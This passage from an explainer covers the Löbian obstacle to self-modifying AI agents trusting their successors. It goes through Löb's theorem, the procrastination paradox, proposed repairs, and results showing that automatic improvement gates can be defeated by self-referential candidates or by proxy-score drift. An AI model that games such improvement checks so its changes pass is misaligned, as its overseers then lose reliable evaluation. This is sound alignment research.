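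The predecessor needs line 2 to rely on its successor's proofs, but not to rely on its own. When it proves Good(b) itself, it has Good(b) as a theorem and can act on it without any theorem about how reliable T is. When the successor is the one acting, the predecessor has no proof of Good(b) and knows only that the successor will have found one. To get from "a proof of Good(b) exists" to Good(b), it needs soundness as a premise, and it may use only premises that T proves.

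### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. T therefore can't prove □φ → φ for any statement φ that it can't settle, even though □φ → φ is only a modest claim that T's own methods are reliable.

The proof uses three facts about provability, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- D1: If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. (T can carry out the check that a given proof is valid.)
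- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one can join them into a proof of ψ.)
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ. (T can reproduce the reasoning behind D1.)

It also uses a self-referential sentence L. The diagonal lemma, a standard result, lets us construct L so that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L is "If this sentence is provable in T, then φ."

Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Then T proves each of the following lines in turn:

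| Line | Statement | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | Construction of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | D1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | D2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | D2, from line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Construction of L, from line 8 |
| 10 | □L | D1, from line 9 |
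| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

The proof never uses the content of φ, so it also works when φ is false. Let φ be Good(e), where e is the action of emptying the depots into the river. If T proves "if Good(e) is provable, then Good(e)", it also proves Good(e). The predecessor's argument needs this assurance for every action the successor might take, so T would have to prove that every such action achieves the goal. But any reasonable description of the vans also lets T prove that emptying the depots doesn't achieve the goal, which would make T inconsistent. A consistent T therefore can't prove the general assurance in line 2 of the predecessor's argument.

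Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. If T proves this, then by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. So a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

### Why the predecessor can't check the actions one by one

T proves □Good(b) → Good(b) for an action b exactly when it proves Good(b). The predecessor could therefore approve its successor by proving Good(b) separately for every action b the successor might take.

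A single van with 20 stops can visit them in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and a program checking a billion per second would need 77 years to check them all. Under the Vingean principle, the predecessor can't shorten the list by predicting which route the successor will choose. The successor will also respond to traffic and weather that the predecessor hasn't seen. The predecessor therefore needs a general statement like line 2, which Löb's theorem blocks.

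### The obstacle with expected utilities

The obstacle also arises when an agent compares expected utilities instead of pursuing a goal that an action either achieves or doesn't, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback policy, such as repeating yesterday's routes, and an intelligent component called the suggester, which isn't fully trusted. The suggester may propose a different action but must attach a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise follows the fallback policy. As long as T's theorems are true, this agent does at least as well in expectation as its fallback policy, however poor the suggester is.

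Suppose yesterday's routes are worth 80, and the program wants to hand over to a version with a better suggester. It can justify the change by proving that

- the change puts the new version in charge and has no other bad effects,
- the new version's fallback policy is worth at least 80, and
- the new version never does worse than its own fallback policy.

Fallenstein and Soares assume that T can prove the claims about the handover and the new fallback policy, which concern the vans and the computer. The claim that the new version never does worse than its fallback is the one its human designers made for the whole architecture, relying on their belief that T is sound. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to use its designers' argument when it builds a successor of the same kind. But if T contained the soundness claim that this argument needs, then by Löb's theorem it would also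 prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the new fallback policy the worst of all policies, whatever it was.

In this model, an action determines both what the vans do and what code the program runs later. Keeping the old code therefore needs the same sort of justification as replacing it, because the unchanged program will still act on proofs in T tomorrow. Fallenstein and Soares write that if their agent's fallback policy is to keep making decisions this way, the agent essentially becomes a Gödel machine, and it would then be very difficult for its suggester to prove anything good enough to act on.

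The obstacle makes an agent too cautious. It makes the van program reject successors that any engineer could see were safe, but it doesn't lead the program to install a planner with the wrong goal. The program's values stay fixed because it can't approve the changes that would make it more capable.

### What happens if the agent assumes its own soundness

We could try to remove this excess caution by adding the missing assurance to T as an axiom, but by Löb's theorem the resulting system proves too much. This can cause bad decisions, as in an example Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox.

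An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. If it trusts its later self's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so waiting is fine. The agent waits, and since every later step is identical, it waits forever.

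This reasoning depends very little on formal logic. It requires only that the agent trust its later self's conclusions without checking their basis. An agent that uses ZFC can't justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as how the paradox is resolved in ZFC, and they warn that a repair for the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. Versions of the paradox have appeared in two attempted repairs.

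### Trusting a weaker successor

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about its own soundness, but it doesn't stop a stronger system from proving that T is sound. The simplest way around this limit is for each agent to give its successor a slightly weaker system than its own.

Let T₀ be the original system T. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. If T₀ is ZFC, all these systems are consistent provided ZFC is consistent with the existence of a certain very large kind of infinite set, which set theorists commonly assume.

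Suppose the van program starts with T₃. The available successors are then as follows:

| Version of the program | System it uses | Successor it can approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| After one rewrite | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| After two rewrites | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| After three rewrites | T₀ | None that uses T₀ |

The original program can reason that its successor will act only if T₂ proves the action good. T₃ includes the assumption that whatever T₂ proves is true, so every action the successor takes will be good. One of those actions may be to build a further successor that uses T₁. The original program doesn't need to examine that further successor, because the first successor will build it only after proving in T₂ that doing so is good. The same argument works for the next two rewrites. The program that uses T₀ can still run the vans, but it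 has no soundness assumption left, so it can't use this argument to justify a successor that also uses T₀.

T₃ allows the program three rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares give the case of T₇, which allows seven, and call the solution unsatisfactory. A program that started with T₁₀₀₀ would use up its rewrites in about 19 years if it replaced its planner every week, or in about 17 minutes if it improved itself every second. In Fallenstein and Soares' model, even leaving the code alone requires trust in a later version, so the number of rewrites left would fall with every decision.

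Assuming the soundness of infinitely many systems doesn't solve the problem. An agent could begin with a system that assumes T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on are all sound, but the successor it approves must use some particular Tₙ. However large n is, it can only go down from then on. Mathematicians can extend the sequence of systems past infinity using ordinal numbers, but every strictly descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

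With each rewrite, the agent also loses the ability to prove some theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by fixed rules. For any particular height of hydra, Peano arithmetic proves that the player must win eventually, but it can't prove that this holds for every height. If we add the assumption that Peano arithmetic is sound, the general statement becomes provable, because we can go from "for every height, there is a proof" to "for every height, it is true". A successor with the weaker system can't prove theorems of this kind. A delivery service would hardly be affected by that, since its routes don't depend on facts about hydras. It would be affected by losing the ability to approve successors, which relies on the same step from provability to truth.

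The program at T₀ could build one more successor in some cases. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so a program using ZFC could build a successor that reasoned only in Peano arithmetic. That successor would give up most of set theory, and its own successors would have to give up more. A chain like this can preserve values for a while, but it isn't a basis for open-ended growth.

### What the theorem leaves open

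Löb's theorem shows that an agent that accepts only proofs in T can't conclude that a successor that also uses T will do what the agent hopes. This doesn't mean that the successor is unsafe. If T is sound, the successor will do what the agent hopes, and people who believe that T is sound can conclude this for themselves.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff report technical methods for avoiding the obstacle, though they think these only partly resolve the underlying puzzles. They don't make the much stronger claim that no agent can trust itself. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) builds on a proof that certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves if they can prove some basic facts about their environment.

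The stronger claim would also have to cover agents that reason in other kinds of logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the argument to logics of knowledge, in which □φ means that the agent knows φ. D3 then becomes the principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it. The paper uses the ingredients of Löb's proof to identify which of these logics run into the obstacle and to construct others that don't. It does not avoid the obstacle by banning self-referential sentences like L, because it argues that people can reason about such sentences and that any advanced artificial agent will be able to as well.

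Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) is more direct evidence against the stronger claim. Weaver adds to Peano arithmetic a predicate for what one may assert, without assuming that every statement either is or isn't assertible. Any such system that is sound about arithmetic effectively verifies its own soundness. But a machine trying to modify its own code still runs into the Löbian difficulty, because it can't affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change. Weaver responds by letting the second agent think but not act.

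This way of dividing the work makes sense for ordinary formal systems too. The successor could propose routes and supply the proofs, while the old program checked each proof and sent out the vans. The old program would then have a proof of Good(b) for each action, so it wouldn't need to assume that T was sound. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the planning could improve a great deal while the standard stayed the same. But the old program would have to stay in charge permanently, and it couldn't use a proof too long for it to read. Designers who believed T was sound would also have to authorize the change of planner, since the program in Fallenstein and Soares' model can't justify it.

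Another possible way out is to require the predecessor to prove less. It would still have to prove that actions affecting the vans achieve the goal, but for changes to its own code it would only have to prove that the later version follows the same rules. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the predecessor can verify the rules by reading the code. However, this approach requires a sharp line between the agent and the rest of the world. If the rules forbid the program to make some change to its own code, it might hire a contractor to make the change, and the rules would classify this as an ordinary action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want agents to regard themselves as part of the world, with no such line.

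Limiting the length of proofs is not enough to remove the obstacle. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, while real programs have finite time and memory, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of the theorem for agents with limited resources for writing and checking proofs.

A better reason to doubt that the obstacle matters in practice is that few agents would decide everything by proof. MIRI conceded this in 2015, when it called formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor but an unlikely basis for all of a real agent's behavior. Fallenstein and Soares still defend the model. They argue that formal logic, though poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world, is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that a self-improving system would probably use it whenever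 it needed very high confidence in some property of its next version. They also expect similar problems with self-reference in frameworks that don't use proofs, because a system by Christiano and colleagues that replaces proof with probability falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. That example shows that giving up certainty doesn't always avoid the problem, though it doesn't show that every probabilistic agent has it.

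The idea of requiring proofs from self-modifying programs has also returned in software research. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each modification carry a proof, so that one can establish properties of a system that can inspect and change itself. Amin thinks progress in program verification and large language models makes the idea worth revisiting. Löb's theorem allows a proof that a rewrite of the dispatcher will never assign two drivers to one van. The obstacle appears when the rewrite replaces the proof checker itself, and the old checker has to establish that whatever the new one accepts will be true.

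## Attempts to repair proof-based trust

One response to Löb's theorem is to keep proof as the standard of trust but change the system the agent uses to prove things. If the new system assumes too little, the agent still can't approve a successor that reasons as it does. If it assumes too much, the agent falls into the procrastination paradox, where it puts off pressing a button forever because it trusts its later self's proof that somebody will press it. Fallenstein and Soares, in their 2015 paper for MIRI, also require the repair to work for successors far more intelligent than the agent.

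### A descent without a bottom

A program that starts with a finite stack of soundness assumptions uses one up at each rewrite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first repair uses an infinite sequence of systems U₀, U₁, U₂, ..., where each Uₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true. A program that uses U₀ can approve a successor that uses U₁, which can approve one that uses U₂, and so on indefinitely.

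Exactly one sequence of systems fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each system's axioms mention the next system. Stiennon reports the proof, by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*. But in this plain form the systems are inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can prove, for all n at once, that each system proves the next one consistent, and an argument like Löb's derives a contradiction from this.

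The remedy attaches a condition to each assumption. Let C(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Uₙ now assumes that if C(n) holds, then Uₙ₊₁ is sound. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can decode the number and confirm C(n), so every system still proves the next one sound. But Peano arithmetic can't confirm C(n) for all n, because that would prove ZFC consistent, so the contradiction can no longer be derived.

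The new systems are consistent if ZFC is. If ZFC were inconsistent, some smallest n would encode a contradiction, C(n) would fail, and Uₙ would be plain Peano arithmetic. The descent would then end at Uₙ, and ZFC can prove that a finite stack of this kind is consistent. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then U₀ is consistent." If U₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, and therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC can do this only if it is inconsistent.

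These systems are consistent but still have false theorems. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky credits Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with the theorem that, in any infinite series of systems that extend Peano arithmetic and each prove the next one sound, every system has only nonstandard models. This means that each system's axioms can hold only in a structure containing extra "numbers" larger than every natural number.

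In the button example, agent n uses Uₙ and presses the button at step n unless Uₙ proves that some later agent will press it. Uₙ proves that agent n + 1 either presses the button or has a proof in Uₙ₊₁ that a later agent will. Uₙ also proves that Uₙ₊₁ is sound, so it proves that some agent after agent n presses the button, and agent n does nothing. The same argument applies to every n, so nobody ever presses the button, yet every system in the series proves the false statement that somebody will. The statement is true in a nonstandard model where the press happens at one of the extra steps, after all the ordinary ones.

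One reader, commenting on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, doubts that this problem needs solving. The reasoning shows that each link depends on the next but not that the chain ends, and it can mislead only if the chain never ends. In a finite universe, or with a deadline built into the first agent, some agent would press the button. That is right, and few engineers would leave out the deadline. But the paradox also tests the logic. A program that reasons in U₀ has at least one false theorem, and its designers have no guarantee that its false theorems are limited to cases like this one.

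### Trusting less of what the successor proves

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* removes the false theorems by weakening the assumption. Uₙ now assumes, under the same condition C(n), only that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all these assumptions are true, so all the systems are sound.

Consistency is enough to justify trust in statements of the form "for every k, P(k)", where a computer can check P(k) for any given k. Suppose Uₙ₊₁ proved a false statement of this form. P(k) would fail for some k, and Peano arithmetic, which is part of Uₙ₊₁, could prove that it fails. Uₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent. So if Uₙ assumes that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, it can accept every statement of this form that Uₙ₊₁ proves.

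Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is to avoid destroying the world, assuming that the world is computable and that one can check whether it has survived up to a given time. For the van program, "no van ever enters the river" qualifies because it can be checked at each moment. "Parcel 12 will arrive some day" does not qualify, because no finite check can refute it, but adding a deadline, as in "Parcel 12 will arrive by Friday", solves the problem. The restriction is therefore less limiting than it seems, since people usually want their parcels by some date.

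The descent still loses theorems at each step, because Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent and Uₙ₊₁ can't prove that about itself. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the systems have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of mathematical strength. A program that starts there can approve an unlimited line of successors without any of them becoming weaker by that measure.

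Logicians have since worked out how much more each system could prove about the next. A system is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a k such that P(k)", where P is again checkable. It is 2-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "there is a k such that, for every m, P(k, m)". According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025), a computer can list an infinite sequence of 1-consistent systems that each prove the next one 1-consistent, but the corresponding claim for 2-consistency is false. An agent presses the button only if no proof of a certain kind exists, so "somebody will press the button" means that there is an agent for which every candidate proof fails. This statement has the second form, so the result for 1-consistency does not cover it.

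An agent that compares expected utilities can use the weaker kind of trust too, provided it discounts the future. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that must prove that an action a is at least as good as its fallback action f. Let γₜ be the weight of step t, and let u(a, t) be the expected utility at step t, between 0 and 1, if the agent takes action a now. The claim that a is at least as good as f is equivalent to the following, for every T and every T′:

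Σ_{t ≤ T} γₜ · u(a, t) + Σ_{t > T} γₜ ≥ Σ_{t ≤ T′} γₜ · u(f, t)

The left side is the sum of what a yields through step T plus the best possible result at every later step. If the utilities, the weights and the sum of all the weights are rational and computable, a computer can check any single case. The whole claim therefore has a form that Uₙ can trust when Uₙ₊₁ proves it.

Suppose the button yields 1 per step once pressed, and γₜ = 0.9ᵗ. Pressing it now is worth 10 in total. An agent that waits at step 0 can get at most 9, while pressing now yields slightly more than 9 within the first 22 steps. The inequality therefore fails with T = 0 and T′ = 21, so no consistent system in the sequence could prove that waiting is as good as pressing. In the original paradox, waiting lost nothing at any finite step, so there was no such failure.

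### A parameter that falls by one

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's second repair lets every generation use the same system. They call it parametric polymorphism, a programming term for code that works unchanged on many types of data. Here, a single proof works for every value of a number κ (kappa).

In a simplified form, T(κ) is Peano arithmetic with an additional symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number, and an axiom for every formula φ:

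If κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The agent may trust what its system proves about κ, but only after lowering κ by one. Write Safe(s, t) for the statement that no disaster happens from step s through step t. The polymorphic criterion allows an agent at step t to take action b only if T(κ) proves

b → Safe(t, t + κ)

Suppose the van program, at step 0, is considering whether to install a planner that will act at step 1 under the same criterion. It can check directly that the installation causes no disaster at step 0. If κ = 0, it has nothing more to prove. If κ > 0, it can use the fact that the new planner will take an action b′ only if T(κ) proves b′ → Safe(1, 1 + κ). The axiom lets the program replace κ with κ − 1 and conclude b′ → Safe(1, κ). Step 0 and steps 1 through κ are therefore safe, so the program has proved Safe(0, κ) and may install the planner.

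At step 1, that planner wants to install a third one. It checks directly that step 1 is safe. The third planner will take an action b″ only if T(κ) proves b″ → Safe(2, 2 + κ), which by the axiom implies b″ → Safe(2, 1 + κ). Together, these give Safe(1, 1 + κ), as the criterion requires at step 1. This proof is the same as the first, with every step number raised by one.

If we set κ to 2 from the first program's point of view, the chain of trust looks like this:

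| Planner | Value of κ at which the first program relies on it | Steps covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Second | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Third | 0 | 2 |

If κ were 1,000, the chain would have a thousand planners after the first. Because no planner assigns κ a value, trust doesn't shrink from one generation to the next, and the thousandth planner can approve a successor just as the first did.

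T(κ) is also sound, and we can show this one value of κ at a time. For κ = 0, the additional axioms assert nothing, so every theorem is true. If every theorem is true for κ = 5, then the axioms are true for κ = 6, because at 6 they assert only statements that T(κ) has proved, which therefore hold at 5. So every theorem is true for κ = 6 too, and the same step works for each higher value. People who follow this argument can conclude that the van program will be safe for any number of steps, but the program can't, because T(κ) has no proof that covers all values of κ at once.

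The same feature prevents the procrastination paradox. To justify waiting, the agent would have to prove that somebody will press the button even if κ = 0, where the axiom gives it no reason to trust its later self. It can't prove this, so it presses the button. But it also couldn't hand the job to a successor with an excellent plan for pressing the button later, unless the first agent could check the plan itself. Again, the repair works for goals that can be divided into requirements for each step, with deadlines where necessary. For such goals, an agent with a correct model of the world can use proof to keep growing more capable indefinitely while its goal stays fixed.

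### A working reflection principle in HOL4

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) moved from pencil and paper to software. They implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). People write formal proofs in a proof assistant, and the computer checks each inference.

They kept all the usual axioms and added one, which says that a very large kind of infinite set exists. With this assumption, they can build a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in that model, and they show how to ensure that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it, so φ is true whenever HOL proves it. Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument, because the reasoning uses an assumption that the system under discussion lacks.

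Assuming one large set gives one level of trust, as in the finite stack. Fallenstein and Kumar then assume an infinite hierarchy of large sets and use it to implement model polymorphism, a relative of parametric polymorphism in which a proof holds across a range of models. They show that an existing proof assistant can carry out this kind of reasoning in full formal detail. However, the reasoning depends on assumptions about infinity that no experiment could test. A mathematician may accept these readily, but an agent would have to start with them or have some other reason to adopt them.

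### Changing the license to act

A designer could also keep the same formal system and change the conditions under which the agent may act. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver imagines a machine M that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. M builds an assistant that uses the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M can't act on the report, because it can't infer A from the fact that A is provable. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.

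Letting M act on a proof of □A as well as a proof of A is an incomplete fix. M may be able to prove only "A or □A", which ought to be enough for it to act but is not a proof of either one. M may also prove that every instance of a general rule is provable without being able to prove the rule. Weaver gives an example that applies to every consistent system with arithmetic. Take the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in this system." The system can prove that each instance is provable, because if n encodes no such proof, the system can verify that mechanically, and if n does encode one, the system proves everything. But the general rule is equivalent to the system's consistency, which the system can't prove.

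Weaver therefore adds his predicate for assertibility, written here as Assert(A). One axiom, capture, is that A implies Assert(A). He leaves out the reverse principle, release, that Assert(A) implies A, and gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences that contain the predicate. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible." If L holds, then by definition it is not assertible, but by capture it is, so the system refutes L. With release, the system could also prove that L is not assertible, which is L itself, and so reach a contradiction. Without release and excluded middle, the reasoning stops before the contradiction.

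In exchange, the system proves that all its theorems are assertible. It shows this first for the axioms and then for each inference in a proof. Designers can let M act whenever it proves Assert(A). If M has proved "A or □A", it can derive Assert(A) in either case, from A by capture and from □A by the result that its theorems are assertible. Acting on Assert(A) is also safe, because Weaver's second theorem shows that if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, the system never proves Assert(A) for a false arithmetical sentence A.

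This works well for an assistant that reports theorems, but less well for a successor that acts on them. Suppose the successor takes action b once it has proved Assert(Good(b)). The predecessor knows that Assert(Good(b)) is a theorem, so it can conclude Assert(Assert(Good(b))). It would need release to remove the outer Assert. Each generation adds another Assert, and the predecessor has weaker evidence about its successor's actions than the successor has.

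### Dropping an axiom about knowledge

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* drops the counterpart of D3 for knowledge, which logicians call positive introspection or Axiom 4. Most logics of knowledge contain or imply this axiom, along with the truth axiom, which says that whatever an agent knows is true. If the language allows self-referential sentences, the two axioms together imply that the agent knows every sentence. The standard logic of belief has a similar fault, because it implies both that the agent never believes a contradiction and that it does believe one.

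The paper's remedy is to drop Axiom 4 for both knowledge and belief. The agent's knowledge is still true, but the agent doesn't always know whether it knows something. In place of Axiom 4, the first of the paper's two logics has an axiom called Reasonable Belief, under which an agent that believes φ can't also believe that it doesn't know φ. The second logic has a weaker version, under which an agent that believes φ can't know that it doesn't know φ. Both versions allow an agent to suspect that some of its beliefs aren't knowledge.

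Dropping Axiom 4 turns out not to be enough. Both logics keep the truth axiom and the rule that an agent knows every theorem, and both allow self-referential sentences. Let S say "the agent does not know S":

1. By the truth axiom, if the agent knows S, then S is true, and so the agent doesn't know S.
2. Therefore the agent doesn't know S. This is now a theorem.
3. S says exactly that, so S is a theorem too.
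4. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows S, which contradicts line 2.

Logicians call this the knower paradox, and its derivation doesn't use Axiom 4. The paper proves that Löb's theorem doesn't follow from its axioms, which is weaker than proving that the axioms are consistent when such sentences exist. To avoid the paradox, its agents would also have to give up the truth axiom, the rule about theorems or some of their self-reference. The paper leaves giving up the truth axiom to future work.

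It's also unclear whether a proof-based agent could use this repair. For provability, the counterpart of Axiom 4 holds for any system strong enough to check its own proofs, so a designer can't remove it without removing that ability. For example, a van program that can read its own proof log can check what it has proved.

### Limits on any automatic check

The repairs so far concern what an agent can prove about a successor like itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) studies what any automatic check can achieve, whether it uses proofs, tests or a reward model. It treats agents as programs. A score J, which need not be computable, gives each program's true quality. A program q is a strict improvement over p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is a procedure that always halts and either approves or rejects the change from p to q. It is sound if it approves only strict improvements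 and complete if it approves all of them.

No gate can be both, even for a very simple score. Let J(p) be 1 if program p, given the input 0, eventually halts with the output 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program scores 0, and a candidate q runs the gate on itself. If the gate approves the change to q, q outputs 0, and if the gate rejects it, q outputs 1. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. Either decision is a mistake, because q scores no better than the current program if the gate approves it and scores higher if the gate rejects it.

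Moser and colleagues acknowledge that, for a single gate, this comes close to restating Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide nontrivial questions about what other programs do. They also show that a gate fails even if it only has to pick one improvement from a stream of proposals, because the stream can contain a candidate that depends on the gate's choice. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time fails too, because a computer could simulate every outcome of its coin flips and recover a perfect gate. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

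Their result also limits every repair of proof-based trust. A gate that demands a proof in a sound system accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. This is because a computer can list all the pairs of programs for which a proof exists, but not all the pairs for which the improvement is real. The Löbian obstacle was a worse restriction, because it made the agent reject successors that reason exactly as it does, which are the ones it most needs to approve. Parametric polymorphism lifts that restriction for some goals, and Moser and colleagues' theorems do not rule this out.

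The impossibility depends on candidates that can run for any length of time. If the gate scores each candidate only on what it does within T steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, it can run them all, which makes it sound and complete for the time-limited score. The self-referential candidate no longer works as a counterexample because it would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

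The time-limited score is only a proxy for the true one, however, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises the first while lowering the second. With ten tasks, the series goes as follows:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved given enough time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

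The first program solves every task, but too slowly to get any credit. Each update makes the program solve one task quickly and stop solving another, so the gate approves all five updates. This can happen without self-reference or any attempt to fool the gate, as long as some correct behavior takes longer than the gate's time limit.

The construction shows that drift is possible, but not how common it is. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally rerunning the evaluation with a larger limit, an easy precaution that makes the lost tasks visible. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of these checks. A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evaluates its offspring by benchmark scores, works in this bounded setting and has the same gap between proxy and objective.

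### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

All this work assumes that an agent needs something like a proof before it changes itself. But people predict their own future behavior well enough to make plans without first showing that their reasoning is sound. An intelligent machine might be able to do the same, and some critics of MIRI's research have concluded that the obstacle comes from choosing an unrealistic model.

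The usual answer is that small risks add up over many changes. A human mind running as software could rewrite itself, perhaps a billion times. If each change had an independent chance p of corrupting its values, the chance that its values would survive them all would be (1 − p) to the power of a billion. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, p would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary human judgment has never been nearly that reliable about anything so complicated. On this view, such a mind would have to rely on formal proof for most changes or make far fewer of them.

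A system could require a proof of safety for every change, but defenders of the research argue that this brings back the Löbian obstacle when the successor also acts on proofs. Each version could instead prove only that the next one follows the same rules, but then no version could ever improve the logic it uses for its proofs.

The argument from numbers is weaker than it looks because it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody finds and fixes them afterwards. If someone outside the system can test it and restore an earlier version, a bad change need not be permanent. A proof also guarantees only the formal statement it proves, so if there is a 1 percent chance that this statement gets the goal wrong, a billion valid proofs won't reduce that chance. The obstacle matters most for a system that rewrites its own standards of reasoning very many times when nobody can undo the result.

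Designers may be able to avoid building such a system. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* thinks that research on the obstacle is important for aligning an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but that aligning such an AI is considerably harder. The commenter would prefer research on systems with a fixed "meta level", a learning algorithm that stays the same while what it learns becomes very powerful. That might make safety easier to argue for. It still leaves the original tiling question of whether the system would keep its learning algorithm unchanged once it was able to change it.

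Demski has moved away from proof as the basis of trust, citing the serious obstacles that Löb's theorem raised. Armstrong's observation about probabilistic agents did not come with a tiling result. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues try to supply one for agents that maximize expected utility.

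## Trust by expected utility

In 2013, Armstrong checked whether the proof of Löb's theorem still works for an agent that assigns probabilities to statements instead of proving them. The proof relies on D3, which says that if T proves φ, then T can also prove that it proves φ. The probabilistic counterpart would be that an agent that gives φ a probability of at least 90 percent is practically certain that it does so. But an agent can't always know its own probabilities that exactly. One example is the sentence "The agent gives this sentence a probability below 30 percent." The sentence is false if the agent gives it 30 percent and true if the agent gives it 29 percent, so an agent that knew its exact probability would always have a reason to change it.

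The system by Christiano and colleagues avoids this by letting the agent know its own probabilities only approximately, with a margin of error that can be as small as we like but not zero. The agent then settles on a probability of about 30 percent. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its exact probability is slightly under 30 percent and a 70 percent chance that it is slightly over.

This margin stops Löb's proof. The sentence L is now "If the agent gives this sentence at least 90 percent, then φ." Each use of D3 loses a little accuracy, so instead of deriving L, as the original proof does, the new one derives only something like "If the agent gives L at least 90.1 percent, then φ." This is weaker than L because its condition is harder to meet, so the proof can't continue.

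Armstrong also gave a counterexample, so no other proof of the theorem can work. Let φ be 0 = 1. The agent can disprove 0 = 1, and if it knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability far below 90 percent. It can therefore prove "If I give 0 = 1 at least 90 percent, then 0 = 1," since the condition is false, without accepting that 0 = 1. The corresponding statement about T, "If T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1," amounts to saying that T is consistent, which T can't prove.

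So Löb's theorem no longer shows that an agent can't rely on a successor that reasons exactly as it does. According to a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, the probabilistic route is attractive because its results may be strong enough and its solutions look much less suspicious than those for proof-based agents. But removing this obstacle doesn't give the agent a reason to trust its successor. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warns that the obstacle isn't resolved until someone has a version of the theory that a computer can run and has worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it. Armstrong's point also concerns only beliefs, and an agent could accept everything its successor believes but still object to how the successor acts on those beliefs.

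### A decision theory that recommends its own replacement

Causal decision theory gives rise to such objections even when the successor has the same goal as its predecessor. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would rewrite itself before the prediction so as to take only the closed box, with its possible $1 million, and leave the $1,000 in the open one. It would do so even if the predictor were unreliable. Suppose the predictor is right with probability r. The agent can work out what each kind of successor would earn on average:

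Takes only the closed box: r · 1,000,000

Takes both boxes: (1 − r) · 1,000,000 + 1,000

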